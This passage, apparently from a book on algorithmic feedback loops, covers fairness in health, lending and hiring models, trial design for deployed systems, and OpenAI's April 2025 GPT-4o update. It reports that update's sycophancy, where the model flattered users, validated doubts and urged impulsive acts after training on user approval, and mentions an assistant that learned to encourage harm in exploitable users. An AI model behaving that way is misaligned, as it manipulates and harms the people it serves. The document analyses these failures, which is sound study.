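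The experiment changed two things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. In the researchers' simulations, which predicted the experimental results fairly well, separate rankings had the larger effect on the distance between left-wing and right-wing readers. Each combination of topic and ranking had only three lists, too few for a significance test that treats each list as a single observation. Participants had to click on exactly one article, and the study measured what they chose to read, not whether their opinions changed.

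In the simulations, average results levelled off after 200 to 300 interactions instead of becoming ever more extreme. Readers' tastes were fixed and they could still reach the lower articles, so the ranking had only limited influence over what they clicked. However, the ranking settled at a more extreme level than the shared ranking did, and more clicks of the same kind would not have corrected this.

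A platform can correct for position by giving more weight to clicks on items that few people see, much as the police correction allows for visits. This requires a good estimate of how likely people were to see each item. De Pasquale and colleagues also discuss showing some items at random, which provides data on items the system would otherwise rank too low to test. The celebrity video campaign provided such data by accident when it revealed an interest that the feed had underestimated. Showing items at random also means that some users will see items they like less, and a platform that judges itself by engagement will tend to count this as a loss.

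## Which people bear the errors

A feed that promotes whatever most people click on serves users with unusual tastes worst, and this may never show up in its average results. The same problem can affect any system whose operator judges it by an average.

Suppose a benefit agency sends a letter to 100,000 claimants, each of whom has a 50% chance of replying, and then texts them all a reminder. For 90% of them, the reminder raises that chance by 10 percentage points. The other 10% distrust texts about money, and the reminder lowers their chance by 10 points. The agency gains 9,000 replies from the majority and loses 1,000 from the minority. It records an average gain of 8 points and keeps sending texts.

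If the agency makes a single forecast for everyone, the average effect, +8, gives the smallest mean squared error. This forecast is off by 2 points for the majority and 18 points for the minority. Separate forecasts would be more accurate, but the agency first has to find out that the groups differ. In a trial with 2,000 claimants, half of whom get a text, the standard error of the average effect is about 2 points, so a gain of 8 points is clear. Only about 200 of those claimants belong to the minority, and the standard error for them is about 7 points, so the agency could easily mistake their loss of 10 points for chance.

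### A health algorithm that predicted cost

A model can also predict its target accurately for every group and still harm one of them, if that target is a poor proxy for what matters. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

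The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their medical costs in the next. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments, and doctors considered enrolling others above the 55th. The researchers obtained scores and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital, and compared the health of patients with the same score.

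At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. Yet the cost predictions were about right for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs the following year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. A test of subgroup calibration that compared predicted and actual costs within each group would have shown little error.

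The two results are consistent because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including practical barriers to getting care, mistrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. If one group receives 80% as much care as another at every level of illness, its members must be 25% sicker to reach the same cost.

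To see how many places were at stake, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which an algorithm can only predict. The researchers therefore also trained three new algorithms that differed only in their target. The table describes the patients each one placed at or above the 97th percentile:

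| Target | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The patients selected this way account for less spending, which is a disadvantage for a health system that wants the programme to save money.

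The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing the target to a mixture of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. A small sample can be enough to check the target. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports that 1,024 patients, with equal numbers of Black and White patients, were enough to identify the least biased of the three targets.

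### When poorly served users leave

Patients rarely know that an algorithm has scored them, but people who use a speech recogniser notice when it misunderstands them, and may give up on it. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, worked out what happens if the operator keeps retraining on the users who remain. Each round has three steps:

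1. The operator trains the model that has the lowest average error for current users.
2. A fraction ν(R) of each group stays, where R is the group's average error and ν falls as R rises.
3. New users join, b of them from each group, and the operator retrains the model on the new mix.

If a group has λ users now, it will have λν(R) + b in the next round, where ν(R) is the share of users who stay when the error is R, and b is the number who join. If the error stays constant, the group's size settles at b/(1 − ν(R)). Suppose two groups each gain 1,000 new users a month, and the share who leave each month equals the error rate. With error rates of 10% and 30%, the groups settle at 10,000 and about 3,300 users. Retraining then favours the larger group. If the error rates become 8% and 40%, the groups move towards 12,500 and 2,500 users, and the next model will favour the larger group even more.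 New arrivals keep the smaller group from vanishing, but its service may still get worse.

The loop can start even when both groups are the same size and get equally good service. In an example from Hashimoto and colleagues, one group wants the value −1, the other wants +1, and the service gives everyone a single value θ. A user's loss is the squared distance between θ and the value they want, so the best θ for equal groups is 0, which gives everyone a loss of 1. Let r be the share of users who stay at this loss, and let s be the fall in that share for each extra unit of loss.

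Now suppose that chance makes one group larger by a small proportion δ and the other smaller by the same proportion. The best value of θ moves towards the larger group by δ. That group's loss falls by about 2δ, so the share of its users who stay rises by 2sδ. In the next round, the group's lead is

(r + 2s) × δ.

The lead grows if r + 2s is above 1. With the retention function the researchers chose, ν = exp(−loss), r and s are both 0.37, and a small lead grows by about 10% per round. If r is 0.5 and s is 0.2, perhaps because most people leave for unrelated reasons, the lead shrinks by 10% per round.

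Hashimoto and colleagues propose distributionally robust optimisation as a remedy. The operator minimises the highest average loss that any reweighting of the users could produce, within a limit on how far the weights can move. If every group makes up at least a fraction a of users, a limit of (1/a − 1)², measured by the chi-squared distance, lets all the weight fall on any one group. In practice, the operator ignores users whose loss is below a cutoff η and minimises the average of (loss − η)² over the rest. The operator doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, information that many services don't record.

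In a simulation with two groups, ordinary training kept both groups' accuracy high at first, but on most runs one group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. A robust training method kept that group's accuracy at about 80%.

The researchers also tested autocomplete systems on 1,000 participants, who copied out tweets in either African-American or Standard American English and then said whether they would keep using the system. Their answers were used to simulate the feedback loop. For the African-American tweets, the robust method raised satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%. If these shares held, the group would settle at twice the size, because half as many users would leave each round. Satisfaction with the Standard American tweets fell only slightly. The participants were copying tweets assigned to them, so the test measured how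 well each system handled a dialect but didn't show whether speakers of that dialect would stay.

The cost of the remedy depends on whether one model can serve both groups. In the simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, a single rule worked well for everyone. Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, created artificial data in which no simple rule could do so, and let people change their features in response to the model. After 30 rounds of retraining, with the strongest response at which both methods settled, accuracy was:

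| Training | Majority (80%) | Minority (20%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.8% | 54.0% | 83.8% |
| Robust | 73.8% | 66.0% | 72.5% |

The minority gained 12 points, while the majority, which was four times as large, lost 16. The same problem arises with the benefit agency's reminders, where the single forecast that minimises the worst group's error is an effect of zero, which is wrong by 10 points for everybody. The agency would do much better to find out which claimants distrust texts.

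Robust training also needs somewhat stronger conditions to converge. Peet-Pare and colleagues prove that it does so if ωε, and not just ε, is below γ/β. Here ε is the strength of people's response, ω measures how much the reweighting enlarges the change in the data, and γ and β describe the robust objective, not the original loss.

The method is also sensitive to noise, because it gives extra weight to anyone with a high loss, whether that person belongs to a neglected minority, has a mislabelled record or is attacking the system. Hashimoto and colleagues consider it unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the people it protects may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination. Accuracy may also be the wrong thing to equalise in these settings. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) points out that someone who applies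 for a loan or a job may come back only after an approval.

### How fairness rules affect later scores

Lenders can instead apply a fairness rule to known groups. Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in each group, while equality of opportunity requires this only among people who would repay. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) asked whether such rules help the disadvantaged group once loans have changed people's credit scores.

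Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points, defaulting lowers it by 150, and being refused a loan leaves it unchanged. A loan then raises the score on average only if the probability of repayment is above two-thirds. A lender that earns $1,000 on a good loan and loses $9,000 on a bad one needs a probability above 90% to profit on average, so it refuses many people whose scores a loan would probably raise.

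Now suppose that repayment probabilities in the disadvantaged group, A, are evenly spread from 0% to 100%. If the lender approves the safest fraction β of the group, the average change in score over the whole group is

75β − 112.5β².

Liu and colleagues call this relation the outcome curve. A lender that maximises profit approves 10% of the group and raises its average score by 6.4 points. A fairness rule can have four different effects, depending on the approval rate it leads to:

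- **Between 10% and 57%**, the group's average score rises by more than it would without the rule.
- **Between 57% and 67%**, the score still rises, but by less than it would without the rule.
- **At 67%**, the score stays the same, because the gains and losses cancel out.
- **Above 67%**, the score falls, because too many borrowers default.

The result under demographic parity depends heavily on the group's size. Suppose that repayment probabilities in group B are evenly spread from 87.5% to 100%, so that the lender would approve 80% of B without a rule. With a rule, the most profitable common rate is the one at which the expected profit on the last loan in B exactly offsets the expected loss on the last loan in A, after multiplying each by its group's share of applicants. If A's share is g, this rate is 1/(1.25 + 8.75g):

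| Group A's share of applicants | Common approval rate | Change in A's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | +9.8 |
| 10% | 47% | +10.4 |
| 5% | 59% | +4.9 |
| 2.9% | 67% | 0 |
| 2% | 70% | −2.8 |

The rule does the most harm to the smallest group. When group A is tiny, the lender loses less by approving applicants in A who are likely to default than by refusing good customers in B, so the lender raises A's approval rate almost to B's.

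Equality of opportunity is often more cautious, and it can reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose that in the disadvantaged group, A, 30 of 100 applicants are certain to repay and the other 70 are certain to default. The lender approves the 30, which covers everyone in A who would repay. In group B, 50 of 100 applicants have a 95% chance of repaying and 50 have an 85% chance. The lender approves the first 50, who include only 53% of those in B who would repay. The lender therefore approves a smaller share of applicants in A than in B, but a larger share of those who would repay, so the rule pushes it to approve fewer people in A. Neither rule is always better for the disadvantaged group.

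Liu and colleagues add that a lender may underestimate a disadvantaged group's ability to repay and so approve too few of its members. A fairness rule can then help the group by raising approvals further before the additional loans start to do harm.

Another option is to drop such rules and directly maximise the group's later scores, subject to a limit on the lender's lost profit. In the example, the best approval rate for group A is 33%, which raises its average score by 12.5 points. But the lender would lose $222 per applicant in the group instead of earning $50. If it accepted breaking even on the group, it could approve 20% and raise the average score by 10.5 points. This approach requires a reliable estimate of how loans affect people, which selective labels make hardest to obtain for the applicants whom lenders usually refuse.

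Fairness doesn't always cost the lender money in the long run. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) compares lending rules after each has changed the population. A lender might break even on an applicant with a 90% chance of repaying. If repayment raises that chance to 95%, a second loan earns $500 on average. If the applicant defaults, the lender refuses the next application and loses nothing more. Approving the first loan therefore adds an average of 0.9 × $500 = $450 from the second.

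The researchers simulated 500,000 applicants from American credit score data, in which 12% were Black and 88% White. They varied how much weight the lender gave to reducing the rejection rate of the worse-off group. With the same score changes as in the example above, and a loss of 50 points for a refusal, every weight below about 0.19 (on a scale from 0 to 1) was a poor choice for both the lender and Black applicants. Raising the weight to about 0.19 lowered the approval threshold for Black applicants from a score of about 655 to 580, left the threshold for White applicants unchanged and improved the lender's later results. When the lender tried to equalise rejection rates instead, it also refused more White applicants, and its results were best with no weight on fairness.

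A lender that judges itself by accuracy can miss the harm its loans do to borrowers. Valdrighi and colleagues modelled a case in which defaulting lowered applicants' credit scores and nothing raised them. Giving more loans to Black applicants led to more defaults and lower scores. Yet the lender's measured accuracy later improved, because it could correctly refuse people whom its own loans had made less creditworthy. The study follows applicants for only one round and uses separate thresholds by race, which the law may restrict.

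### When institutions share the same errors

A wrong rejection matters more when other institutions make the same mistake. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the probability that all five reject a given good applicant is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five use the same screening model, the probability is 1 in 10.

Suppose good applicants each apply to the same five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the employers' errors are independent, 41% of good applicants are wrongly rejected at least once, but nearly all of them still get an offer from another employer. If the employers share a model, all five reject the same 10% and none wrongly rejects the other 90%. No employer could detect the difference from its own records, because its error rate is the same in both cases.

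Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. Suppose the five employers all follow a shared model for a fraction w of applicants and make independent decisions about the rest. The probability that all five wrongly reject a good applicant is then 0.1w + 0.1⁵(1 − w):

| Share of applicants under the shared model | Good applicants rejected by all five, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 1% | 101 |
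| 10% | 1,001 |
| 50% | about 5,000 |
| 100% | 10,000 |

In this example, w is also the correlation between any two employers' errors, but the correlation alone does not determine how many people all five reject. Suppose instead that some applicants are more likely than others to be misjudged by each employer, and that these probabilities follow a beta distribution with an average of 10%. A correlation of 0.1 then leads to 61 exclusions per 100,000 instead of 1,001. To measure exclusion, researchers therefore have to match the same applicants across institutions and count how many every institution rejects.

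Several findings suggest that different models often make the same errors. For example, in Zhang and Ma's vaccine scenario, five language models all greatly underestimated how many people would refuse. A health agency that checked one of these models against another would have found that they broadly agreed, even though both were wrong.

Institutions can also share a proxy or a cutoff without sharing a model. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a review that measured the accuracy of the ten most widely used health risk algorithms by how well they predicted cost. A patient who is very ill but uses little care could rank too low on all of them. LendingClub's minimum credit score ruled out nearly half of its applications. Other lenders with the same minimum would have refused those people too, even if the rest of their models were different.

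The obvious remedy is for employers to use different models, even if some are less accurate. If five employers each use a different model that wrongly rejects 12% of good applicants, and the errors are independent, a good applicant to all five gets 0.6 wrong rejections on average, up from 0.5 with a shared model. But only about 2.5 in 100,000 are wrongly rejected by all five, compared with 10,000 with the shared model. This might be better for society, but an individual employer has little reason to choose a less accurate model, because it would bear the extra mistakes while the benefit went to applicants at other firms.

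Buying from different suppliers may also provide little variety. Competing navigation services, for instance, suggested largely the same routes. Human review can also add less independent judgement than it seems to. In the health study, 19.2% of the patients who enrolled in the programme after doctors' review were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted illnesses would have made it 26.9%.

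### Personalised models and their risks

Developers usually train an AI assistant on ratings from many people, which they combine into a single reward. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that the result suits a hypothetical average user. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% want careful qualifications, the assistant learns to be direct with everyone. A user who is also in the minority on length, formality and technical detail gets an assistant that is wrong for them on all four. Developers could instead give each user a different model. On LaMP, a benchmark for personalised writing, personalised models outperformed others by 15% to 30%.

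One drawback of personalisation is that each person provides little data. Suppose people's ideal level of detail varies around the average with a variance of 1, and a single rating from one user has an error variance of 4. The average of four ratings from a user has an error variance of 1, so using it is no more accurate across all users than giving everyone the population average. Shrinkage, which here means going halfway between the user's own average and the population average, works best overall and cuts the mean squared error to 0.5. But for a user whose ideal is 3 units from the population average, the mean squared error is 2.5 with shrinkage and only 1 with the user's own average. Even a personalised assistant can therefore serve unusual people worst until it has much more data about them.

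The most serious objection to personalised assistants is that they could manipulate people. An assistant that knows a user's values, biases and emotional weaknesses can use them to persuade that user, and Gârbacea warns that it could gradually shift people's preferences in ways that benefit its owner. The assistant that learned to encourage harmful behaviour in only the exploitable 2% of simulated users was in a sense highly personalised, because it treated those users differently from the rest. Detailed profiles also threaten privacy, because a system can infer someone's health or politics from harmless-looking choices. An assistant that always confirms its user's current views may also give them little reason to reconsider.

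Gârbacea replies that a single model for everyone influences people too, by making them more alike. In one study cited in support, extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", in which assistants would adapt their tone, length and technical level freely, but would adapt on sensitive or value-laden topics only with safeguards. Facts and safety rules would stay the same for everyone, and users could inspect, correct and delete what the system had inferred about them.

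These limits are sensible, but Gârbacea proposes them without testing them. Enforcing them could be difficult, because encouragement that helps one user finish a course may help another justify gambling. Personalised harm is also harder for auditors to find, since they would have to pose as the kind of user the assistant treats badly.

Personalisation does not correct a bad proxy. A health algorithm that uses cost as a proxy for need could predict every patient's costs perfectly and still rank a Black patient below an equally sick White patient whose care costs $1,801 more.

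## Testing for errors before full deployment

A system's errors do the least damage if the operator finds them while few people depend on it. Testing a model on past data takes little effort, but it only shows how well the model predicts what happened under the old decision rule. The operator can run a trial with real people to learn how the new rule affects them.

Suppose a benefit agency's model predicts who will miss an appointment, and staff phone the 1,000 claimants with the highest predicted risk. The model is accurate on past data, where 60% of these claimants miss their appointments, compared with 30% of the next 1,000. But most people in the first group have changed their phone numbers, so calling them makes no difference, while calling the second group would halve the number who miss, preventing 150 missed appointments. The agency would find this out by phoning a random half of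 each group and comparing attendance between those it phoned and those it did not.

Random assignment makes the two halves alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded, so a difference in attendance too large for chance must come from the calls. Such trials, which technology companies call A/B tests, also let an operator measure the outcome that matters as well as accuracy. In the hypothetical hospital that withheld radiotherapy from patients with poor predictions, a trial comparing survival under the two rules would have revealed harm that the AUC did not show. Simulated people can't replace real ones in such a trial because they are often easier to serve.

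### Assigning predictions at random

A trial can also show whether predictions change the outcomes they are supposed to forecast. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, describe a test for this that an operator can run before training a model:

1. Toss a coin for each person to choose the prediction, "yes" or "no", ignoring everything known about the person.
2. Let whoever uses the predictions act on them, and record what happens.
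3. Compare the outcomes of the "yes" and "no" groups with a chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts are from those expected if both groups had the same rate.
4. If a difference this large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, conclude that the predictions affect outcomes.

The groups must be chosen by coin toss. A lender's high-risk customers default more often than its low-risk customers whether or not the prediction affects them, so comparing groups chosen by a real model would often give a false alarm.

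Let α₀ be the share of people with the outcome after a "no" prediction and α₁ the share after a "yes". With N people in each group, putting the expected counts into the test gives

χ² = 2N(α₀ − α₁)² / [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²].

The threshold for significance at the 5% level is 3.841. Setting χ² to this value and solving for N gives the sample size:

N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²].

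Suppose 30% of a lender's borrowers default after a low-risk prediction and 35% after a high-risk one, because the lender charges the second group more interest. The formula gives a sample size of about 674 people per group. If the default rates are 30% and 31%, it gives about 16,300 per group.

A careful operator would want larger groups than these. The formula puts the expected value of the test statistic at the threshold, and chance moves the statistic above or below that value from one trial to the next, so about half of all trials would miss the effect. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about twice as many people, or roughly 1,380 per group in the first case and 33,300 in the second.

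Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the test on records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated an item's position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. In the full records for men's clothing, position had a tiny but statistically significant effect. The test detected it in only 9% of random samples of 10,000 records and 52% of samples of 100,000. For women's clothing, where the full records showed no effect, the test gave a false alarm in at most about 4% of samples. The exercise shows how much data is needed to detect a weak effect, but it doesn't show how often real predictions change behaviour, because a position on a page is not really a forecast.

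A test on any budget will miss some small effects. With 1,000 people per group and a starting rate of 30%, it will usually miss a difference of less than about 4 points. It can also miss large effects that cancel out. If a high-risk label makes half the borrowers more careful and pushes the other half into default, the overall default rate may be the same in both groups. Finding a difference is good evidence that predictions affect outcomes, but because of these limits, finding none does not prove that they have no effect.

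The harm a random prediction does depends on how people use it. In a video feed, it may lead someone to watch a dull video, but in a hospital, a random prediction of death could lead doctors to withhold treatment that would have saved the patient. Warning the doctors would protect patients, but the doctors would then ignore the predictions, so the test would measure nothing.

Gower-Winter and Krempl argue that testing before deployment may still be more ethical than discovering the effect afterwards, and that a sample-size formula helps limit how many people are exposed. If an effect is too subtle to detect without exposing an unacceptable number of people, they suggest that deploying the model may itself be inappropriate, unless another method can settle the question. But exposing the minimum number is hard to defend in a dangerous setting, because about 1,350 people would bear the risk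 for an even chance of learning anything.

In a less drastic test, a hospital could calculate the real prediction for every patient and show it to doctors only in randomly chosen cases, so no doctor would receive a false one. If patients with the same prediction do worse when their doctors see it, showing the prediction is causing harm. A lender could likewise limit the test by randomising its decisions only for applicants close to the threshold, where a wrong decision costs it least. It would then learn how some of the people it normally refuses repay, but not how those far below the threshold would.

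### When people in a trial affect one another

The results of a well-run small trial can be accurate for a small deployment but wrong for a large one. The usual analysis assumes no interference, meaning that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome.

Suppose 100 people compete for 50 jobs, and an employment agency gives half of them advice that improves their applications. Thirty of the advised people and 20 of the others find work, so the agency measures a gain of 20 percentage points. If it then advises everyone, there are still only 50 jobs, so the gain disappears.

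Something similar happened with a Danish programme for unemployed workers. In *Estimating Equilibrium Effects of Job Search Assistance*, Gautier, Muller and colleagues found that people outside the programme took longer to find jobs once it began in their region. In their model of the labour market, introducing the programme on a large scale would reduce welfare, even though a standard cost-benefit analysis of the trial would recommend it.

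A later Danish experiment directly measured the gap between small and large deployments. Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2022), in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, randomly assigned 92,098 unemployed people to different versions of a page on the public employment agency's website. Some saw the number of vacancies in their chosen occupations. Others saw suggestions for alternative occupations, which an algorithm drew from unemployed people's past successful moves between occupations. A third group saw both, and a control group saw only general information about the site.

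The researchers also varied the share of people who got advice in each municipality. Nobody got it in 10 of Denmark's 98 municipalities, about 60% did in 44, and about 90% did in the other 44. People also look for work in neighbouring areas, so the researchers calculated each person's local share from the home municipality and those bordering it.

Either kind of advice alone raised working hours and earnings by 8.5% to 9.5% over the following year in places where fewer than half of job seekers got advice. Advised people did no better than the control group where more than three-quarters got it. The benefit of suggested occupations fell well before that point, from about 76 extra working hours where the share advised was below 50% to only about 3 where it was between 50% and 75%.

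A comparison that ignored these local differences would have misled the agency. It showed gains of about 2% from vacancy information and no significant gain from suggested occupations after a year. These estimates were far below the gains from a small programme and above those a full programme would produce.

Altmann and colleagues attribute the loss to competition among the people who got advice. Those with similar profiles saw similar suggestions and applied for the same jobs. The control group did not lose out, and may have gained slightly as the advice drew competitors to other jobs. The estimate for small programmes is less certain than the overall sample suggests, because low shares of people getting advice occurred mainly in and around the ten municipalities where nobody got it. The researchers put the gain at "more than 5%" in a summary for IZA World of Labor, but both the summary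 and the original study show it disappearing when most people get advice.

Interference can also exaggerate harm. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) describes an Airbnb experiment that increased the fees hosts pay. When Airbnb raised the fee for individual listings chosen at random, those listings received 0.345 fewer bookings each than the rest. But a guest put off by a higher price could book a similar listing that still had the old fee, which counted as a loss for one group and a gain for the other. If every host paid the higher fee, guests would not have that alternative.

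To measure the error, the researchers grouped similar listings into clusters. In a random quarter of the clusters, they assigned the fee to each listing separately, and in the rest they gave every listing in a cluster the same fee. The estimated loss was 19.76% smaller when they assigned fees by cluster. The true error was probably larger, because guests can still switch between clusters.

Assigning whole groups increases the variance of the estimate. If a cluster contains m people whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as with independent people. With clusters of 100 and a correlation of only 0.02, an operator needs about three times as many people, or about 2,000 borrowers per group instead of 674. *Experimental Design with Host Networks* (2026) describes the same trade-off for Airbnb hosts who work together.

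Even testing on clusters cannot reveal effects that appear only when a system acts on the whole population. If only one of five employers tries a new screening model, the trial cannot show how many good applicants all five would reject if they shared it. An operator can look for some of these effects by treating nearly everyone in a few separate towns, as the Danish researchers did, but a national market or a nationwide social network cannot be divided into separate units in this way.

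### When competing versions learn from the same data

Recommendation systems keep learning during a trial, and the two versions being compared usually learn from the same pool of clicks. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) examined a large company's test of a feed that promoted recently published items. The company introduced the feed in some countries but not others. People in the other countries also began to view more recent items, especially if their tastes overlapped with those of people in the test countries, probably because the shared system had learned from clicks in the test countries which new items were appealing. This evidence is a correlation across countries, but such shared learning would make the two feeds look more alike than they are.

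When two versions of a system share data during a test, the worse version can even get the better result. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, consider a website that recommends cleaning companies and learns from customers' ratings. Suppose company A satisfies 80% of its customers and company B 20%. A "greedy" algorithm sends one customer to each, then always recommends the company with the higher average rating. In 4% of cases (0.2 × 0.2), A disappoints its first customer and B satisfies its first. A's average is then zero and B's can never fall that low, so the algorithm recommends B for ever.

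A better algorithm sometimes picks the company with the lower average rating, which leaves a few customers unhappy but corrects such mistakes. In a trial with shared data, the greedy algorithm uses the results of these experiments without running them on its own customers. It therefore gets higher ratings than the algorithm it depends on. If the greedy algorithm is then deployed for everyone, the experiments stop and the permanent mistakes return.

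Li and colleagues proved this for a general class of problems. An algorithm's loss is the total satisfaction lost because it does not always recommend the best company. When each algorithm runs alone, the greedy algorithm's expected loss grows in proportion to the number of customers, T, while that of a well-designed exploring algorithm grows only as fast as log T. When the two share data, the greedy algorithm's expected loss stays below a fixed limit, while the exploring algorithm's still grows at least as fast as log T. The trial then favours the worse algorithm, however long it runs. Sharing data does not change which algorithm does better in the trial if the worse one is worse because it experiments too much.

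Gradually giving more users to the version that appears better can reveal the problem. If the average result across all users falls as that version's share grows, it was probably relying on the other version's data. Li and colleagues show that this drop would occur in the greedy case but not when both algorithms experiment enough. An operator would also have to rule out a seasonal dip, because this method compares averages from different weeks.

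Letting each version learn only from its own users is the obvious remedy, but it gives both versions less data than they would have after full deployment, which may affect one more than the other. In simulations by Brennan and colleagues, an ordinary trial overstated by nearly ten times, in the worst cases, how often people accepted a version's recommendations. Separating the data, separating both users and items, and assigning clusters of similar users to the same version all reduced the error, but no method was best for every pair of algorithms.

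### Slow effects and small groups

Most trials also end before a feedback loop has had time to develop. In the earlier example of the feed with a logging error, a trial that stopped after the first retraining would have measured only a fifth of the eventual rise in viewing. Sometimes a short trial even makes the worse version look better, as could happen with moreish content or with PredPol in the Baltimore simulation.

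A trial can also miss harm to a small group, such as the benefit agency's claimants who distrusted texts. The smaller the group, the larger the trial has to be. If a new assistant harms only 1% of users, a trial that recruits at random needs 67,400 people in each arm to include 674 of those users per arm.

Recruiting people who are likely to be at risk is far cheaper, if the operator knows who they are. A summary from MIT Media Lab of research with OpenAI reports that chatbot users who became attached easily in relationships, or who regarded the chatbot as a friend, were more likely to report negative effects, and that long daily use went with worse outcomes. These are correlations, so unhappy people may simply use chatbots more, but the findings still suggest whom to include in a trial.

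### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o that flattered users passed both automated tests and a trial with real people before OpenAI released it and later withdrew it. GPT-4o was then a model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains why the tests and trial did not stop the update.

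OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

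The update then went through the usual checks:

- **Automated tests** of abilities and behaviour generally gave good results. None of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy.
- **Safety tests** concentrated on direct harm by malicious users, though they also covered questions about topics such as suicide and health.
- **Expert testers** talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.
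- **A/B tests** with a small number of users suggested that people liked the new version.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation republished by Khaleej Times, reports that engineers made many versions of ChatGPT and tested a handful on users. One, known internally as HH, stood out because people preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it every day.

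OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the figures, and it launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The release ran from Thursday, 24 April, to the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI limited the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

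The A/B test may well have measured users' reactions correctly, but user approval had become part of the training reward and was also a main criterion in the trial, so flattery raised the reward and improved the trial results. Bastani and colleagues found the same kind of flaw in studies that used one model both to choose a decision and to evaluate it. A larger A/B test would only have measured approval more precisely. The testers' doubts were valuable because they came from a source other than user approval.

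The user ratings were probably not the only cause. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer who said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Some of the trouble began earlier. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), another copy of the New York Times investigation, reports that company leaders were already getting puzzling emails in March from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Restoring the previous version may therefore not have fully solved the problem.

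OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for stopping a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions and users' long-term satisfaction, announce updates more clearly, and let volunteers try some new models before release. Volunteers could spot obvious flattery, but people who sign up to test new software may differ from the people an agreeable chatbot harms most.

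The Decoder reports that OpenAI added stricter safeguards to GPT-4o's successor, GPT-5, in October 2025, but also brought back a warmer tone and customisable personalities because users missed GPT-4o's friendliness. That month, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and the company wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, about 0.1% of users, or perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it every day, according to Fortune (2026). Many protested that the newer GPT-5.2 was cold by comparison. These reports do not establish whether the new launch checks would catch a similar update, but OpenAI clearly still faces pressure to give users what they like.

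### Releasing a system in stages

OpenAI released the update to everyone in two days, before it recognised the problem. In a staged release, the operator gives a new version to a small random share of users, waits, and increases the share only if nothing goes wrong.

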